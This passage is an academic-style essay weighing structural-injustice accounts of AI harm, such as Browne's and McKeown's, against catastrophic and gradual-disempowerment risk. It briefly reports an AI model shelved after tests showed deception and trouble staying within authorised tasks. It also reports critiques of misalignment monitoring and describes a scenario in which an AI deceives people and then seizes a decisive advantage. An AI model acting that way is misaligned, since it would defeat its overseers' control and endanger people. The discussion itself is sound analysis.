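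McKeown holds that agents are morally responsible for an injustice if they deliberately sustain it or fail to relieve it when they could. She also argues that their power depends on the support of others. A landlord, for example, can evict a tenant only because courts, police and property law support the eviction. Tenants can try to persuade these supporters to withdraw, or organise to gain power of their own, as workers do when they form a union. By the same reasoning, an AI company's power depends on its investors, its customers and the governments that buy its products or decline to regulate it.

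In Browne's account, the fact that some harm is untraceable does not excuse large AI companies from liability for what can be traced to them. A company that hid dangerous test results would be liable for doing so, however complex the surrounding injustice. Large companies would also be expected to do more about untraceable harm, because she thinks political responsibility depends partly on a person's or institution's resources to effect change. But this responsibility is discretionary, and she resists measuring how much each party has. A company could therefore do very little and say that it had used its discretion.

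Some conduct also fits neither of Browne's categories well. Suppose an AI company lobbies openly and lawfully against a tax that would pay to retrain workers, and legislators say that its arguments changed their votes. Anyone can trace the result to the company, so this is not a structural action. Yet the company has broken no law and, in many countries, no accepted moral norm, so it is not at fault under the liability model. Browne could answer that campaigners should try to change the norm. McKeown can criticise the company straight away, because it helped to preserve a harm that others were trying to relieve.

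McKeown's account is harder to apply to the product itself. A developer that refuses to sell a chatbot to call centres may lose the business to a rival without saving any jobs. It would then lack the capacity to remedy the harm alone, so the responsibility would fall mainly on governments, or on several companies acting together. But her view of company power is more convincing than Browne's, because lobbying is one of the main ways companies use that power.

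### Company safety rules in 2026

A company's safety rules are not only for show if they lead it to hold back a product. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes such a case. OpenAI had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal, which Reuters cited, described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

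This counts against any claim that companies never enforce their own standards. But the standards, the tests and the decision to hold the model back were all OpenAI's own. Since 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Developers still choose much of what their frameworks contain, so the law requires less of a company that sets lower standards.

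In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

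Outside review helped here because METR saw examples that the public could not. But METR can only criticise, and companies can ignore its findings. Browne's first complaint therefore still applies, even though OpenAI held back a model, because a company's good conduct is a poor substitute for a regulator that can demand evidence and act on it. OpenAI's tests and METR's review barely address her second complaint, because both concern how particular models behave.

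### Lay governance

In the published summary of *Putting the Public into the Public Body* (2025), Browne proposes giving lay people a central role in regulators' decisions, to shift the balance between private and public interests inside those bodies. The summary has more detail on the aim than on the procedure. The HFEA is a partial model because Warnock's committee wanted a lay chair and substantial lay membership alongside doctors and scientists.

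A citizens' assembly usually makes recommendations and leaves others to act on them. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended relaxing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban the next year. Lay members of a regulator, by contrast, would stay on to set conditions for companies and check whether they were met. Carnegie UK finds much of the public's engagement with British legislatures "episodic rather than systemic", a weakness that permanent seats could help correct.

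One objection is that lay members would not understand the technology and would depend on industry experts. Moss (2025) partly answers this in *Digital Regulation and Questions of Legitimacy*, arguing that regulators' decisions often involve competing values and interests, which technical knowledge cannot settle. But including lay members does not guarantee that they will be heard. In *Engaging Citizens in Deliberations for Health Policy Development*, Settle found that many features of citizen panels on health policy unintentionally made it harder for members to exchange knowledge.

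The other worry is capture, since lay members who work with an industry for years may come to share its outlook, while members who rotate quickly have less time to learn. Lay members also cannot protect a regulator from the government. Ministers planned to abolish the HFEA even though it had lay members.

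## Structural injustice and catastrophic AI risk

Browne often starts from warnings about AI catastrophe and then turns to a different problem, which is who is responsible for the structural effects of technology. Her 2025 book opens with news stories about machines that surpass human "capability, comprehension, and control", and about technology billionaires imploring each other to abandon AI that poses "profound risks to society". The abstract of her 2024 Turing Lecture, published by King's College, Cambridge, begins in much the same way. In both, she asks what people should do politically before she discusses responsibility.

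The description of Browne's Cambridge course, *AI, Structural Injustice & Political Responsibility*, begins with a quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments stop companies from building it. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that many AI researchers foresee a catastrophe but keep working because they think others would carry on without them. He called this "a stupid state of affairs, and an undignified way for Earth to die", and wanted the rest of humanity to help the industry solve its collective action problem. Browne replaces the mention of Earth dying with an ellipsis. Her phrase "profound risks to society" also matches part of "profound risks to society and humanity", from the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful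 models. She may have cut both for length, and she keeps the word "catastrophe" in the Yudkowsky quotation. But the risk she goes on to name in the course description is to people who rely on paid work.

Browne makes no sustained argument for or against existential risk in her chapter summaries, the course description or the lecture abstract. Browne (2025) cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which take the danger seriously. She also cites sceptics, such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who calls superintelligence a flawed concept, but these citations do not commit her to either side. The index to Browne's book lists Yudkowsky on a single page and has no heading for existential risk, extinction or superintelligence. A chapter could discuss the subject under another name, but it is unlikely to be a major theme.

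### What each framing sees when AI replaces people

According to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), most discussion of large-scale AI risk concerns two scenarios. In one, somebody deliberately misuses AI, for example to make a biological weapon. In the other, an AI system with aims its developers did not intend deceives people for a time, then acts suddenly to gain a decisive advantage. Both scenarios differ from structural injustice in almost every respect.

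| | Structural injustice | Sudden catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | A group is worse off because of arrangements that most people accept | Mass death, extinction or lasting loss of human control |
| How it comes about | Many lawful, ordinary acts combine over years | Someone misuses a powerful model, or the model acts against its developers' intentions |
| Who must act | Everyone who helps to sustain the injustice, with the state coordinating | Developers of the most powerful models, and governments able to stop them |
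| By what means | New rules and institutions, including lay governance | Safety tests, security measures, and limits on training or release |

Suppose insurance companies gradually replace their claims handlers with AI, and later let it set prices and choose investments. Browne's account draws attention to the people who can no longer find such work, and to how many decisions are left for humans. Each insurer acts lawfully under pressure from competitors, and customers reasonably choose cheaper policies. The result could be unjust even if the software never makes a mistake.

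Someone worried about sudden catastrophe would ask whether the software might pursue aims nobody gave it, which other computer systems it can reach, and whether anyone left at the company could notice a problem and switch it off. If good tests showed that the software could not do serious damage, this worry would largely disappear, but the claims handlers would still be out of work. Keeping them all employed would not make a dangerous model safer either.

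Much of the case for worrying about catastrophe depends on weighing harms against benefits. Himmelreich and Lim do not discuss extinction, but they compare this approach with a structural one. One of the three problems they find is that it is usually applied to individuals, so it can miss small disadvantages that add up across a group. Another is that it does not easily account for wrongs that leave people better off, as when an employer secretly tracks its staff with AI and uses the data to serve them healthier lunches.

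Their third objection is that adding up harms requires a theory of how to weigh them, and people will dispute any such theory. They borrow an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a man called Jones is in agony in a television station's transmission room, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match. If enough fans are watching, simple addition might favour leaving him there. Extinction raises the same problem on a larger scale, since even a tiny chance of it could outweigh every present injustice. Yet the case for preventing extinction does not require weighing harms so precisely, because everyone alive would lose, including people who already suffer injustice. Governments also need some way to set priorities, and Browne offers no method for comparing a shortage of work with a small chance of disaster.

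Himmelreich and Lim's main example is more favourable to the structural approach. The software American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care predicted medical costs equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered the bias in 2019, calculated that correcting it would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A test of whether the software predicted costs accurately, as its developers intended, would have missed the problem. On Browne's strict definition, only part of this case is structural, because the decision to use cost as a measure of health can be traced to the people who made it.

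### Catastrophe without a culprit

The race between AI companies that Yudkowsky describes is a structural problem in the loose sense. A researcher can reason that quitting would change nothing, and a company can reason that pausing would only help its rivals. Similarly, Rosa, Browne's London tenant, would not solve the housing shortage by giving up her lease. But a small number of companies lead the AI race, they know who their competitors are, and many of their staff foresee the danger. If one company's model caused a disaster, it might well be possible to trace the disaster to that company. The race is therefore closer to what McKeown calls avoidable injustice than to structural injustice in Browne's strict sense, although it may be that no company can end the race alone.

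Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or "coordinated power-seeking" by machines. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, and about 60% goes to paying for labour.

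If AI does most of the work, workers earn less and have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what workers want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. Attempts to protect people in one of these areas therefore face pressure from the others.

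In the insurance example, a company that kept its human staff might lose customers to cheaper rivals. Students who expect AI to do the work would stop training for it, and employers would stop paying for training. Eventually insurers would need AI because few people would still know how to do the job. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". It closely resembles Young's account of housing, because each student makes a sensible choice and together they remove the alternative to AI. In the milder outcome, people remain wealthy but lose influence over the economy. In the worst, they compete with AI for land and energy and cannot afford basic necessities.

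Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), uses the term "accumulative" for danger that builds up in this way. She contrasts it with decisive risk, where the catastrophe is, in the philosopher Toby Ord's words, "a single decisive event". In her scenario, as summarised in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken society until it collapses. Researchers usually call such harms ethical or social risks. Kasirzadeh thinks they can also lead to existential catastrophe, so on her account reducing present harms is partly a way to prevent it.

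Browne does not make these arguments, and they differ from hers in what they treat as normal. Kulveit and colleagues say they are not trying to establish whether today's economies and states are just. They describe these systems as "fairly aligned" with what people want, and fear losing that alignment. Browne thinks accepted arrangements already produce injustice, as they did for Sandy. In her account some groups lose while others benefit, whereas under gradual disempowerment even the owners of AI companies might eventually lose control. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to lobby for automation, which would make part of the process traceable.

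Kulveit and colleagues' argument creates a difficulty for Browne's remedy, which relies on the state to coordinate change. A state that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes might have little reason to listen to lay members of its regulators. This is a reason to set up regulators with lay members early, while workers and taxpayers still have bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

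Technical tests are of limited help because the danger does not come from one faulty system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It places much of the response after development, in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's economic needs are met. Browne wants public bodies to take on tasks of this kind.

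Jedlička finds both gradual scenarios too fatalistic because they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Insurance staff could strike, for example, and voters could demand limits on automation. But Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, because a strike loses much of its force once AI can do the strikers' work. Jedlička gives good reason to expect resistance, but less reason to expect it to succeed, particularly if it comes late.

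### The case for limiting dangerous models first

People who fear a sudden catastrophe can accept everything Browne says about paid work and still reject her priorities. A dangerous model has an identifiable developer, and a government can require tests before the model's release, demand better security or forbid its training without changing the habits of millions of people. People suffer when a housing policy fails for ten years, but a later government can replace the policy, whereas nobody could reverse human extinction. Browne's discretionary responsibility also fits such a danger poorly, because a developer's mistake might leave no time for others to make up for it.

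Public bodies also take years to set up. Parliament created the HFEA, the fertility regulator, twelve years after the first IVF baby was born. That is a long time in AI, where companies release new models several times a year.

Yudkowsky thinks even strict testing would be inadequate. In his TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he calls for an end to large training runs and says nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent them. But the case for binding limits requires only a serious chance of irreversible harm and tests that can find at least some dangerous models, so one can accept it without sharing his certainty that everyone will die.

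Browne could support such limits, since she calls fault-based approaches vital. She could add that they also depend on a state willing to confront the industry, which is why she worries about the regulatory gift. But a legislature can empower an existing body to block a model much faster than it can redesign hundreds of regulators. This strongly supports limiting dangerous models first, though it gives little reason to postpone work on Browne's problem, since safe software can still put people out of work.

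### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Governments could in principle deal with both dangers, but some critics fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already causes. In June 2023 Margrethe Vestager, then a European commissioner, said discrimination was a more pressing AI risk than human extinction. Browne cites the Guardian's report of the remark.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the fear that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), reports three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its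 benefits, then reported how worried they were about different risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about existential ones.

These results are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about extinction must mean less about jobs. But a few headlines influence people much less than years of news coverage, and the experiments measured public concern, not what governments do. Legislators have limited time, and a committee cannot spend the same afternoon on both biological weapons and unemployment. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk and does nothing about the loss of paid work, but this does not prove that one concern displaced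 the other, since legislators might otherwise have passed no AI law at all. To find out, researchers would need to compare hearings, bills and budgets from before and after warnings of extinction became prominent in 2023.
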